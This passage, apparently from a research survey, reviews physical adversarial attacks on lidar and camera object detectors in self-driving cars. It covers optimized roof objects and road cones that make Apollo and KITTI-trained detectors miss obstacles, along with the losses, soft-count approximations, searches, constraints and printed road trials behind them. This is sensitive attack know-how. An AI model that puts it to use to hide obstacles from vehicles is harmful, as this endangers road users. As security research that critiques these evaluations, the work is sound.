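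These remedies suit cameras because a pixel collects light over a small area, so its colour changes gradually as an edge crosses it. A simulated lidar beam has no width, so it either hits the object or misses it. Blending the two outcomes would put a point in empty space between the object and the wall behind it. Averaging over many scans doesn't solve the problem either. The average loss changes smoothly as the outline grows, but the average of the separate gradients still omits the jumps in loss that occur when a beam switches between missing and hitting the object.

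The simulation recasts the beams after every step, so an object can gain or lose points as its shape changes. These gains and losses are only a side effect, because the gradient doesn't account for the benefit of catching another beam. This omission may matter, since a few extra points near a car's edges were enough to hide many cars in the position attack by Zhu, Miao and colleagues.

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not using a gradient for the shape. It builds a traffic cone from small, flat, partly transparent discs instead of triangles. It renders one image of the cone's depth and another of its opacity from the lidar's position, reads both along each beam, and keeps a return only where the opacity is high enough. It optimizes the cone's colours by gradient to fool camera networks, but chooses the shape by testing a fixed set of candidate deformations and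 keeping the best, because the simulation and the detectors include steps that have no useful gradient.

### Adding the object to a recorded scene

LiDAR-Adv then merges the simulated points into a real scan. For each beam in that scan, it keeps either the recorded point or the point where the beam hits the mesh, whichever is nearer to the sensor. Any part of the mesh below the road has no effect, because the beam reaches the road first. The merged scan has one point per beam, like a real scan.

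Beams generated from a specification don't pair up with recorded points in this way. Tu and colleagues take the union of the two sets, which leaves the scenery behind the object in the scan, as if the object were see-through. For a rooftop object, this probably causes little error on the car itself. If the sensor is 1.73 m high and the car is 20 m away with a 1.5 m roof, a beam that hits the object 10 cm above the roof falls by less than 1 cm per metre. Without the object, it would have cleared the rest of the roof and landed behind the car. The error would be larger if another vehicle stood between the sensor and the object, since the union keeps the object's points even when the real sensor couldn't see them. Tu and colleagues chose the roof partly because other traffic is less likely to hide it.

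Cui and colleagues remove object points hidden by the recorded scene and recorded points hidden by the object. They divide the lidar's view into small angular cells and discard an object point if it lies more than a set tolerance behind the nearest recorded point in its cell. They then delete recorded points that lie more than that tolerance behind the object. This is an approximation, because two points in the same cell need not lie on the same beam.

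The two lidar-and-camera detectors that Cui and colleagues attacked, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, combine the current lidar sweep with nine and ten earlier ones, respectively. The nuScenes lidar turns 20 times a second, so a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m in ten sweeps, and the beams land on different parts of a stationary object as the car moves. Copying the current points into the earlier sweeps would repeat one sampling pattern, so they simulate each sweep from the sensor's position at the time and then align the results. The way they built the earlier sweeps affected both how well the detectors found the unaltered cone and how effective the attack appeared. A simulation of one scan, as in LiDAR-Adv and the KITTI studies, therefore can't simply be reused against detectors that combine several sweeps.

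### Finding the roof

Placing an object on a car's roof also requires knowing where the roof is. KITTI's labels include a box around each car that gives its overall length, width and height, but not where the cabin begins and ends. The lidar points don't show this well either, because the sensor views the roof at a very shallow angle and records few points on it.

Tu and colleagues estimated the roof by fitting a complete car model to the points. They started from a collection of 3D car models and represented each as a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any place in space to the car's surface. They compressed the collection with principal component analysis, so that a short list of numbers, called a latent code, describes a whole car.

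For each car in a scan, Tu and colleagues searched for the code whose surface had the smallest sum of squared distances to the recorded points. They then converted the function for that code into a mesh using a standard procedure called marching cubes. They treated the top 20 cm of the mesh as the roof and placed the object at the roof's centre, turned to match the car's heading.

This recovers surfaces that the sensor never recorded, but their shape comes from the model collection, so a car unlike any in the collection would get a roof in slightly the wrong place. The method also needs enough points to fit, so Tu and colleagues dropped cars with fewer than ten, which left 6,864 vehicles for optimizing the shapes. The results don't cover the excluded cars, which are mostly distant or hidden.

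Cheng and colleagues found no public code for the fitting method, so they rebuilt it using car models from ApolloScape, another driving dataset. They treated the top 20 cm of each car as the roof. Their objects may therefore sit in slightly different places from those of Tu and colleagues on the same KITTI cars, which adds a small difference between the two studies unrelated to the shapes.

### Sorting points into cells

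The detector sorts the scan's points into cells. In a row of cells one unit wide, two neighbouring cells centred at 0 and 1 meet at 0.5. A single point at 0.3 gives the first cell a count of 1 and the second a count of 0. Moving the point to 0.31 changes neither count, so the gradient of the counts with respect to the point's position is zero. Moving it past 0.5 swaps the counts, and the gradient doesn't exist at that boundary. The gradient is therefore never useful for a detector that uses only counts or occupancy, however well the renderer works.

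LiDAR-Adv replaces the hard count with a soft one that splits each point's count among nearby cells. Each cell's share is 1 minus the point's distance from the cell's centre, so the point at 0.3 adds 0.7 to the cell at 0 and 0.3 to the cell at 1. If the point moves to 0.31, the shares become 0.69 and 0.31. The counts now change smoothly as points move, so the gradient can pass through them. In three dimensions, each point's count is split among eight cells, and each cell's share is the product of its shares along the three axes.

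The drawback is that soft counts can be fractions, while the network was trained on whole numbers. Cao, Wang and colleagues give the example of a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) among cubic cells of side 1. The point lies inside the cell centred at (1, 1, 0), where its true count is 1. Its soft count there is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the other 0.496 is spread over seven cells that are really empty. Apollo's network gave different outputs on such inputs than on the real counts, and Cao and colleagues found that this made it harder for objects optimized on the approximation to work on the original system.

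Both groups therefore made the soft count sharper by replacing the straight-line distance with one based on tanh. This S-shaped curve stays close to its lowest value until a point nears the boundary, then rises quickly to its highest. A steepness setting controls how sudden the rise is. For points at 0.30 and 0.48 in the row of cells above, the table shows how much each adds to the count of the cell centred at 0 under the MSF-ADV formula, and how fast that amount falls as the point moves towards the boundary.

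| Counting method | Count at 0.30 | Fall per unit moved | Count at 0.48 | Fall per unit moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight-line shares | 0.70 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Tanh, steepness 20 | 0.9997 | 0.013 | 0.69 | 8.6 |
| Tanh, steepness 100 | 1.000 | practically 0 | 0.98 | 3.5 |

A steeper curve gives more accurate counts, but its gradient is useful only close to the boundary. In tests on 20 driving scenes, Cao, Wang and colleagues found that MSF-ADV succeeded in 75% of scenes with a steepness of 10, all of them with 100, and 60% with 1,000. They conclude that the approximation is critical to the attack. These results fit the trade-off in the table, since a steepness of 10 probably blurs the counts too much and 1,000 probably leaves too few points with a useful gradient. In 2019, Cao and colleagues had proposed mixing the two kinds of distance in adjustable proportions.

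MSF-ADV uses each point's share in a cell to calculate the other quantities that detectors use. The count is the sum of the shares, and the mean height is the share-weighted average of the points' heights. The maximum height is the largest product of share and height, so it depends on accurate shares. With the straight-line version, a single point 1.5 m above the road with a share of 0.504 would give a maximum height of 0.76 m.

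Occupancy is 1 for any count above zero, so it has no useful gradient even when the count is soft. Both methods calculate occupancy as usual in the forward pass, then treat it as equal to the count when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is usable but doesn't match the forward calculation. With the usual forward calculation, a share of 0.3 also marks a neighbouring cell as fully occupied, which is another reason to prefer a steep curve.

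The density version of PIXOR needs no such approximation, because it takes soft counts as its actual input. Its gradient is correct except at the object's outline. For ordinary PIXOR, Tu and colleagues used a gradient-free search.

The problem is less severe for networks that learn their own cell features. In PointPillars, for example, moving a point by 1 cm changes the input even if the point stays in the same pillar, so the gradient misses only the change that occurs when the point crosses into another pillar. Cheng and colleagues computed gradients through PointPillars, SECOND, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN, though they say it is difficult to pass them back through the second stage of a two-stage detector. Sorting points into cells is not differentiable, and Chandorkar et al. (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, list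 voxels and pillars among the non-differentiable steps that standard gradient attacks fail to account for. Gradient attacks are still possible, however, on detectors that also pass the points' coordinates to the network.

Any approximation can mislead the optimizer if the shape comes to depend on the approximation's errors. Cao and colleagues tested for this by running one of their objects through both their approximation and unmodified Apollo at nine positions. Neither detected it at any position, which is a useful check, though on a small sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same kinds of renderer and approximation in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* to attack cars that share sensor data with one another. They warn that allowing larger changes to the shape makes it fit the approximation too closely and work less reliably on the real system.

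### Searching without a gradient

When no gradient is available, an attacker can still change the shape, run the detector and keep the change if the loss falls. This also works in the black-box setting. Unlike the gradient, this search accounts for beams that start or stop hitting the object and for points that move into another cell, because it runs the complete simulation each time.

Cao and colleagues used an evolutionary search. Each round, it adds random changes to the vertices of the current shapes to make 500 candidates, runs the detector on each, and keeps the best five to start the next round. Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with 16 candidates at a time. It keeps the best and makes the others by mixing the vertex positions of two parent shapes, choosing better parents more often. It then adds random changes to some of these new shapes.

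The search takes a lot of computation because it runs the detector so many times. Tu and colleagues wanted one shape that works on many cars, so they scored each candidate by its average over 100 runs. One generation of 16 candidates takes up to 1,600 runs. The algorithm reduces the size and frequency of its random changes only after 100 generations without improvement, so a single stall can take 160,000 runs.

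Random changes are inefficient because a mesh with 162 vertices has 486 adjustable coordinates, and a random change to all of them is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear over a small step, the best of 500 random changes lowers it by only about 14% as much as a step of the same length down the gradient. Computing the gradient takes one run of the detector and one backward pass.

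Cao, Wang and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with a gradient method on MSF-ADV, using a traffic cone whose vertices could move up to 2 cm in each dimension. The genetic algorithm tried 2,000 shapes per scene and rarely succeeded, while the gradient method reached the same loss after 133. The saving in computation is less than fifteenfold, because a gradient step takes more computation than a single detector run. Tu and colleagues, however, found that their genetic algorithm did about as well as gradients on the density version of PIXOR. The two results don't conflict, because 2,000 tries is little more than one generation of Tu and colleagues' search. The search by Cao, Wang and colleagues also had to fool a camera network and stay within a tight limit on the shape.

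*LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a toolkit for testing lidar networks, still uses this kind of search. Its black-box attack on 3D detectors, LiDAttack, needs only the detector's outputs. It combines a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. The toolkit's version changes the points of the scan directly, without a mesh. Searching over fewer numbers can also reduce the computation needed. *OBJVanish* (2025) uses a text-to-3D generator and varies the attributes of pedestrian models, such as what a person is carrying, instead of moving individual vertices.

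Cheng and colleagues changed the shape using the gradient of a surrogate, a detector they had full access to, and then ran the target detector on the changed shape. They kept the change only if the target's loss fell. Each step needs only one or two runs of the target, far fewer than a generation of a genetic search, but it makes progress only when a change that weakens the surrogate also weakens the target.

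## What the optimization minimizes and what limits the shape

Gradient methods and random searches both change a shape to lower a loss. The main part of the loss measures how confidently the detector still finds the target. A smaller part, weighted by λ, grows as the shape becomes harder to build. Hard limits on size or movement restrict the shape further.

### Lowering the scores

Tu and colleagues calculate their hiding loss from the detector's proposals. A proposal is relevant if its confidence score *s* is above 0.1 and its IoU with the car's true box is also above 0.1. The loss adds up one term for each relevant proposal:

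*L* = Σ −IoU · log(1 − *s*)

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes each term positive. Each term approaches zero as its score approaches zero, and grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

Suppose a car has two relevant proposals. One has a score *s* of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, and adds 0.8 × 2.30 = 1.84 to the loss. The other has a score of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.5, and adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. The confident, well-placed box makes up 91% of the total and also has a much larger gradient. Detectors calculate a score by passing an unbounded number, the logit, through an S-shaped function that outputs values between 0 and 1. As the logit decreases, the proposal's term falls at a rate of IoU × *s*, which is 0.72 for the first box and 0.15 for the second.

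Many weak boxes can outweigh a strong one. Twenty proposals like the second one would add 3.6 to the sum, about twice as much as the strong box. Tu and colleagues found that they had to suppress all the relevant proposals, since any that survives can become the final detection. Once a proposal's score falls below 0.1, it drops out of the sum, and the optimization works only on the rest.

In this loss, IoU only weights the scores, so the optimization lowers scores rather than shifting boxes. Tu and colleagues chose to lower scores because they considered missed detections the most serious failure. Their success rate also counts a car as lost when a confident box falls below an IoU of 0.7. The loss can fall a long way without hiding the car. If the strong box's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, its term in the loss shrinks from 1.84 to 0.73, but most detectors would still report the car.

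Apollo's network does not generate object proposals, so Cao and colleagues used its output for each ground cell. To hide an object, they minimized the network's detection confidence in the cells inside the object's box. Apollo discards a cluster of cells if its average confidence is too low, so lowering the confidence in these cells can make Apollo discard the object.

To change an object's label, the attack has to keep the object detected while making the network choose another class. The loss for each cell is the true class's score minus the target class's score, multiplied by the detection confidence. If the true class leads by 2 and the confidence is 0.8, the loss is 1.6. Halving the confidence would halve the loss, so while the true class leads, minimizing the loss also favours hiding the object. If the target class then takes the lead by 1, the loss is −0.8, and raising the confidence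 to 0.9 lowers it to −0.9. The confidence factor therefore helps keep the object detected only after the label has changed.

Cao, Wang and colleagues had to hide an object from both a camera network and a lidar network, whose outputs Apollo combines using hand-written rules. Gradients can't pass through those rules, so the researchers minimized the sum of the two networks' confidence values. If neither network detects the object, no rule for combining their outputs can restore it.

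### Moving the box instead

A strict IoU test also counts a misplaced box as a miss, so an attacker could try to move the box. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared three families of loss. Mislocalization losses reduce the IoU between the proposals and the true box. Misrecognition losses reduce the proposals' scores. They either ignore IoU or use it only as a fixed weight, as the loss of Tu and colleagues does. Combined losses let the gradient change both the IoU and the scores.

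They also tried different ways of including the score in the loss. The table shows how strongly three versions of the loss push down the logits of the two proposals above, with IoU fixed.

| Term for each proposal | Score 0.9, IoU 0.8 | Score 0.3, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −IoU · log(1 − *s*) | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| IoU · *s* | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| IoU · logit | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Multiplying IoU by the score gives a low-scoring box a larger gradient than a high-scoring one, because the sigmoid that produces the score is nearly flat at high scores. Using the logit instead of the score avoids this. Cheng and colleagues tried the logit because logit losses had worked well in attacks on image classifiers.

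Two-stage detectors also require a choice of where to apply the loss. A loss on the first stage is meant to leave the second stage with no good proposals. A loss on the second stage targets the final scores directly, but its gradient is hard to pass back through that stage. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier studies usually attacked the first stage by default.

They report that the logarithmic loss is ineffective on the second stage when scores are close to 1, and propose IoU · *s* for that case. The slopes in the table suggest the opposite, since the logarithmic loss is steepest for confident boxes. Rounding might explain the problem, because a computer can round 1 − *s* to zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Their results don't show a consistent advantage for the replacement. On PointRCNN's second stage, the logarithmic misrecognition loss reached 24.4% in BEV and the replacement reached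 23.9%.

The next table summarizes their comparison on KITTI, where the attacker had full access to each detector. It gives the relative drop in BEV mAP, in percent, as a range when a family includes several formulas.

| Detector and stage attacked | Mislocalization | Misrecognition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 15.6–16.4 | 23.3–25.5 | 16.9–17.7 |
| PointRCNN, first stage | 21.6–24.4 | 23.8–27.1 | 25.3–25.7 |
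| PointRCNN, second stage | 15.0–22.8 | 23.9–26.7 | 25.0–25.6 |
| Voxel R-CNN, first stage | 15.1–15.2 | 15.1–15.2 | 15.2 |
| Voxel R-CNN, second stage | 14.9–15.2 | 15.0–15.1 | 15.1–15.2 |

Misrecognition losses generally did better than mislocalization losses, most clearly on PointPillars. The logarithmic loss worked best on PointPillars, IoU · *s* on PointRCNN's first stage, and the logit version on its second. Attacking the first stage was usually more effective, but the logit version did better on the second stage (26.7%) than on the first (23.8%). On Voxel R-CNN, the choice made almost no difference. Each result is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of a point or two could be noise.

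The mislocalization and misrecognition losses had much more similar effects on PointPillars when Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy with 3D boxes. The mislocalization losses cut 3D mAP by 42.9% to 44.3%, and the logarithmic misrecognition loss cut it by 46.5%. This fits the geometry of the 3D test, which a box can fail if any object on the roof stretches it upwards.

The method used to update the shape mattered at least as much as the loss. Cheng and colleagues also ran the attack with Tu and colleagues' original settings, including Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. On PointPillars, this cut BEV mAP by 12.2%, while the same logarithmic loss with plain gradient descent cut it by 25.5%. One possible reason is that, at each step, Adam moves vertices that beams rarely hit nearly as far as those they hit often. Across five detectors, plain gradient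 descent did at least as well as Adam, though the best step size varied a hundredfold between detectors.

### What "physically realizable" means

The phrase "physically realizable" has two meanings in these papers. The first is that a real sensor could produce the points in the scan, which simulating the beams guarantees, apart from errors in the simulation. The second is that people could build the object and put it in place. Cheng and colleagues express this second requirement as a yes-or-no condition on the mesh, but say that it is hard to implement directly. They and the other researchers use substitutes that an optimizer can handle, such as limits on size, smoothness and movement.

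Tu and colleagues built the size limit into the formula for each vertex. The optimizer can change a vertex's stored value freely, but the formula keeps the resulting position inside a fixed box. They preferred this to moving stray vertices back after each step because such corrections interfere with the Adam optimizer's record of earlier steps. Each vertex must also stay in its original quadrant, so it can't cross to the other side of the object.

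They list the limits as 0.7 m, 0.7 m and 0.5 m. The formula lets each coordinate range from minus to plus its limit, so these are half-widths and the object can be up to 1.4 m wide and 1 m tall. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues and suggests that the position-attack study compared its method with a much smaller mesh than the original.

Cheng and colleagues found that larger starting spheres made much more effective attacks, with PointPillars the most sensitive to size and PointRCNN the least. They used a radius of 0.7 m to keep the object physically plausible. They also tried spheres with 12, 42, 162 and 642 vertices, and 162 worked best overall.

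### Smoothness and movement

A jagged mesh is hard to make and may scan unpredictably, so Tu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues add a Laplacian loss. It measures how far each vertex lies from the average position of its neighbours:

*L*_lap = Σᵢ ‖**v**ᵢ − (1/|*N*(*i*)|) Σⱼ **v**ⱼ‖²

Here *N*(*i*) is the set of vertices joined to vertex *i* by an edge, |*N*(*i*)| is the number of vertices in that set, and the inner sum runs over them. A vertex in the middle of a flat, even patch adds nothing. A spike adds the square of its height, plus a little more because it shifts the average calculated for each of its neighbours.

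Tu and colleagues multiply the Laplacian loss by 0.001, so it has very little effect. Suppose a vertex on a flat patch has six neighbours, each of which also has six neighbours. If positions are in metres, like the size limits, pulling the vertex out by 10 cm adds about 0.012 to the Laplacian loss and 0.000012 to the total. In the example above, lowering the strong box's score by two millionths would more than offset this. Even if all 162 vertices were 10 cm from their neighbours' averages, the total would rise by only 0.0016. The term probably matters most for vertices that no beam reaches, where the hiding loss has no gradient.

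This loss also changes with the size of the whole mesh. Each vertex of a sphere lies slightly outside the average of its neighbours, so shrinking the sphere lowers the loss. Cao and colleagues avoid this by comparing how neighbouring vertices move from their starting places instead of comparing their positions. Their term sums the squared differences between these movements, so a traffic cone can keep its sharp rim without increasing this term. They also penalize the total squared movement, which keeps the object close to the original.

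Cao, Wang and colleagues use the same comparison of movements with a much larger weight of 20. If one vertex with six neighbours moves 2 cm along one axis and the others stay still, the loss rises by nearly 0.1, which is enough to matter alongside the networks' confidence values. With a weight of 200, the attack's success rate in 20 test scenes fell from 100% to 65%.

The optimization also limits each vertex to 2 cm of movement along each axis. For the traffic cone, the three movements added up to 5.9 cm per vertex on average, out of a possible 6 cm. Nearly every vertex therefore reached its limit along all three axes, and the limit controlled the attack's strength. The cone went undetected in all 100 test scenes with a 2 cm limit, in 93 with a 1 cm limit, and in 76 with a 0.5 cm limit.

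### What these limits leave out

None of these terms measures whether a machine can make the object. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this separately on their cones. Every mesh was watertight, meaning its surface had no holes, and passed a commercial checking program. These are weak tests of the optimized shape, because the attack only moves vertices and leaves the connections between them unchanged, so a watertight starting mesh stays watertight. The meshes passed even without the smoothness term, when 89% of their triangles cut through other triangles.

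The smoothness term reduced that share to 14% and lowered the average curvature to about that of an ordinary cone, without lowering the success rate. Simplifying the mesh as well reduced the share to 0.5%, but the success rate fell to 92%. The smoothness term therefore helps prevent triangles from crossing, at least with a large weight, although it was not designed to.

None of the formulas include weight. The starting ellipsoid of Tu and colleagues encloses about one cubic metre, so a solid object with the density of water would weigh about a tonne. A hollow one would be lighter, but a mesh describes only the outer surface, not the thickness of the shell, so it doesn't show whether the shell would bend or break.

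The constraints also don't ensure that an object could be attached to a roof or stand on the road. Tu and colleagues prevent the mesh as a whole from moving up or down, so that it doesn't sink into the car or hover above it. But each lower vertex can still rise almost to the height of the mesh's centre, so the underside can curve away from the roof. Their method doesn't require a flat base or account for wind or braking. Cao, Wang and colleagues penalize changes in the height of an object's lowest point, because the lidar can't see any part below the road, but a cone balancing on a single vertex could still satisfy that condition.

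The limits cover only geometry, so they also ignore how strongly the surface reflects infrared light, which can change what a real sensor records. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the usual size and smoothness limits "do not adequately capture physical feasibility", and they call for constraints that better represent plausible objects but still have a usable gradient. Their own method uses both limits, so the criticism applies to it too.

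*OBJVanish* (2025) instead restricts the search to combinations of existing things, using 3D models of 13 real objects, such as boxes and umbrellas. The optimization chooses a verb, an object and a position from fixed lists, and a text-to-3D generator turns the resulting sentence into a model of a person with that object. The gradient of a loss based on the detector's confidence guides the choice of words. People then recreate the arrangement with the real object, using images of the model for reference, so they don't need to 3D-print anything.

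A person can test directly whether they can hold an umbrella a certain way, which largely settles the questions of weight and strength. The remaining uncertainty is whether the recreated pose and object match the generated model closely enough. The search is also limited to a fixed list of phrases.

### One shape for many scenes

A shape optimized for a single scan may depend on exactly where the beams landed in that scan. A universal shape is one optimized over many scenes and vehicles. Tu and colleagues optimized each shape over all the cars in their training scans and tested it on cars from other scans. Cao and colleagues also call one of their objects universal, but they varied only its position and orientation. Tu and colleagues objected that an object designed for one scan might not work in other scenes.

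Even with perfect optimization, a universal shape can't have a lower average loss than the best shapes chosen separately for each scene, because one shape has to compromise between scenes. Suppose shape A has a loss of 0 in one scene and 2 in another, shape B has the reverse, and shape C has 0.8 in both. Choosing the best shape for each scene gives an average loss of 0, while the best single shape, C, gives 0.8. Optimizing a universal shape also takes more computation, because each update has to use many scans to estimate the average loss.

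The average also gives some cars more influence than others, because the hiding loss of Tu and colleagues sums over all relevant proposals without dividing by their number. A nearby car with many proposals can therefore outweigh a distant one with few, although both count equally in the success rate.

To make the object work at more than one position and angle, the attacker lowers the average loss over several random positions and orientations, a method called expectation over transformation. Cao and colleagues optimized one object for nine positions, up to 50 cm from its original place along each axis, and another for nine angles, only up to 10 degrees to either side. Apollo missed both objects every time at the positions and angles they were optimized for. At positions that the optimization had not used, the attack succeeded in 96 of 100 trials within 50 cm and in 91 of 100 between 50 cm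 and 1 m.

While optimizing the cone, Cao, Wang and colleagues sampled distances from 5 to 35 m, sideways shifts of up to 30 cm and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They then tested it at random distances in the same range, within 10 cm of the lane's centre. On average, it worked at 96% of positions, compared with 80% for a cone optimized without this sampling. The shape is therefore robust to the car's approach, but it isn't universal, because they optimized each cone for one recorded road scene and assumed that the attacker could collect data from the target road in advance.

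All of these methods minimize a sum or an average, which can be low even if the detector finds the object easily at a few positions. A stricter method would minimize the highest loss over all positions, so that each optimization step targets the position where the object is easiest to detect.

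## Objects on the road that are missed or mislabelled

An adversarial object can also stand on the road itself, and the attack succeeds if the detector misses it or mislabels it. This gives an attacker more control than placing an object on a car's roof, because the optimizer can change all the surfaces that return lidar points from the object, while a car with an object on its roof still returns its usual points.

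The main studies of such objects attack Baidu's Apollo, probably because its lidar network is meant to detect obstacles of any kind and so should report a cube in the lane, whatever label it assigns. A network trained on KITTI to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists is supposed to ignore a box on the road, so missing one isn't an error.

### A cube that Apollo misses in simulation

In LiDAR-Adv, Cao and colleagues started from cubes with edges of 50 or 75 cm and tested the optimized objects at 45 combinations of position and orientation. With full access to Apollo 2.0's network, they hid the 50 cm object at 32 of the 45 poses (71%) and the 75 cm object at 23 (51%). With an evolutionary search that used only the network's outputs, they hid the 50 cm object at 28 poses (62%) and the 75 cm object at 16 (36%).

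The larger object is harder to hide with either method. At the same distance, 2.25 times as many beams hit a face of the 75 cm cube as hit a face of the 50 cm cube. The larger cube also covers more ground cells, and the attack has to keep the detector's confidence low in all of them.

The gradient method's advantage is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If the poses were independent trials, the gap between the two methods would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the 9-point gap at 50 cm could easily be chance and the 15-point gap at 75 cm would be only weak evidence of a real difference. The survey *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient method's rate as 71% without mentioning the lower rate for the larger object. It also describes the evolutionary search's rates as low, although at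 50 cm that search succeeded in only four fewer poses than the gradient method.

Cao and colleagues do not report how often Apollo missed an unoptimized cube at the same 45 poses, so some of the misses might not be due to the optimization. This matters most for the 75 cm object from the evolutionary search, which Apollo missed at 36% of the poses. In their later road trial, Apollo missed a plain box in 33% of the frames.

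The simulation reuses the beams of one recorded scan, so the 45 poses vary where the object stands but not the sampling pattern. Guesmi and Shafique similarly criticize the evaluation data, which they describe as a few hundred frames that the researchers collected themselves. They also say that missing code and experimental detail left gaps in the study.

For a test closer to real driving, Cao and colleagues optimized single objects over several positions or angles. At new positions up to a metre away, the hiding rate stayed above 90%. In four sets of ten trials at new angles, the object stayed hidden in eight to ten trials of each set. They noted that some rates were higher at new settings than at the settings used in the optimization, but these differences mean little because a single trial in a set of ten changes the rate by 10 points.

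Viewing angles up to 10 degrees to either side are enough for a car approaching in the object's lane, because the car sees the object from nearly the same direction throughout. A car passing 3.5 m to one side sees the object 10 degrees off its direction of travel when the object is 20 m ahead, and 35 degrees off when it is 5 m ahead.

### Printed cubes on a real road

Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed an object at full size, put it on a road and drove past it in a car with a Velodyne HDL-64E. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames. They repeated the drive with a box of the same size in the same place, and Apollo detected it in 12 of 18 frames. They attribute the difference in total frames to the car's speed.

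The control shows that Apollo could detect something of that size there, but not reliably. Frames from one drive are far from independent. At ten scans a second, 36 frames take 3.6 seconds, and anything peculiar to that drive, such as the car's exact path, could affect most of them at once. The 36 misses in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if every frame were an independent trial with a one-third chance of a miss, in which case such a run would happen by luck about once in 150 quadrillion attempts. Cao and colleagues describe a single drive-by with each object, so the evidence is closer to one trial of each than to 54 trials.

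Cao, Wang and colleagues report a larger trial in the MSF-ADV paper. They used a printed 75 cm adversarial cube, the same model of lidar, and the lidar network from Apollo 2.5, which was then the latest. They drove around the cube on a rarely used road with no other traffic and recorded it from the front and left. The network detected the adversarial cube in 1 of 108 frames, and a plain cube of the same size in 84 of 99.

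This result is stronger because the network missed the plain cube in only 15% of the frames and the views came from two sides. It still covers only one object on one road, and the two trials are not independent replications, since the 2019 paper's three joint first authors also share first authorship of the 2021 paper.

Neither paper says what the plain box was made of. Apollo's network takes reflectance as an input, and a printed object may reflect infrared light differently from an ordinary box. Testing a plain cube from the same printer would have separated the effect of shape from that of material.

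### One shape against camera and lidar

MSF-ADV optimizes one shape to hide from both the lidar and the camera. Moving a vertex shifts the lidar points and changes the object's outline and shading in the image. Cao, Wang and colleagues did not change the colour because that would make the object more conspicuous and harder to print accurately.

They tested the lidar networks from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5. The 5.5 network has 65% more trainable parameters. They paired each with two camera networks, the one in Apollo 5.5 and YOLO v3, a general image detector included in Autoware.AI, another open driving platform. An attack counted as successful only if both the lidar and the camera network missed the object. This is strict, because a real system might also discard an object that only one network had found.

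The test objects were a traffic cone 1 m tall, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. For each object, the researchers chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the networks always detected the unaltered version, so that scenes where the object was already hard to see couldn't count as successes. They placed the object 7 m ahead of the sensor, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph. A 1 m cone at that distance returns roughly 200 points, based on the geometry of the HDL-64E, so a shortage of points can't explain why a network misses it.

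The attack hid the cone and the bench in all 100 scenes with every pair of networks the researchers tried. The toy car was harder to hide, with success rates of 91% and 93% against the newer lidar network and 96% and 97% against the older one. They suggest that the car was harder because cars feature so heavily in the networks' training data. They also conclude that the latest Apollo models are the most robust, but a gap of four or five scenes in 100 between the networks is weak evidence for that.

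Cao, Wang and colleagues tested their optimized cones against a better control than most studies in this field use. They made cones with random dents, which moved each vertex by 3.35 cm on average, slightly more than the 3.28 cm of the optimized cones. The randomly dented cones went undetected in 8% of the scenes and the optimized ones in 100%, so the size of the dents explains little of the effect. The genetic algorithm they compared with their gradient method succeeded in 9% of the scenes, barely more than the random dents.

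The 8% may understate how much random damage affects the lidar network alone, because a dented cone counted as a success only if both the lidar and camera networks missed it.

LiDAR-Adv's cube had a success rate of 71% and MSF-ADV's cone 100%, but the scenes and versions of Apollo also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the method improved. The soft-count approximation may explain part of the gap. LiDAR-Adv mainly used a steepness of 20 in its soft counts, and Cao, Wang and colleagues found that MSF-ADV was more sensitive to steepness than to any other setting they varied.

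LiDAR-Adv used a single beam pattern and MSF-ADV made a new shape for each scene, so neither simulated test measures whether one shape goes undetected on many roads.

Cao, Wang and colleagues tested each cone at other distances in its own scene. The cones optimized over random positions had a 96% success rate, which hardly changed across the three distance ranges, the farthest of which was 25 to 35 m. This is surprising because a cone returns only about a dozen points at 30 m, compared with 200 at 7 m.

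One possible explanation is that having fewer points gives the attacker less to work with but also gives the detector less evidence that anything is there, and the two effects cancel out. The paper gives no success rates for a plain cone at these distances, and its scenes were chosen because the networks detected the plain cone in them, mostly at 7 m. Some of the misses at 30 m may therefore have nothing to do with the optimized shape. The cones optimized without random positions don't settle this, because they were adversarial too.

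### The miniature road

Cao, Wang and colleagues no longer had access to the car with the lidar by the time they finished MSF-ADV, so they tested the cone against both camera and lidar on a model road in their laboratory. They printed a plain cone and an adversarial cone at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 cm tall, and stood them on a road image printed on paper. They photographed the cones with an iPhone and scanned them with a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-laser lidar, then enlarged the lidar points to full size.

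They tried 20 random positions in a 6 cm square about 45 cm from the sensors, equivalent to about 3 m on a real road. With the networks from Apollo 5.5, the system detected the plain cone at 19 positions. Both networks missed the adversarial cone at 18 of those 19. At the twentieth position, the system missed the plain cone but detected the adversarial one. The adversarial cone also went undetected at 17 of 20 positions with the older lidar network, for which they had not optimized it.

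| Printed test | Lidar network | Plain object missed | Adversarial object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object passed by a car, 2019 | Apollo 2.0 | 6 of 18 frames | 36 of 36 frames |
| 75 cm cube, car driven around it, 2021 | Apollo 2.5 | 15 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, camera and lidar, 2021 | Apollo 5.5 | 1 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |

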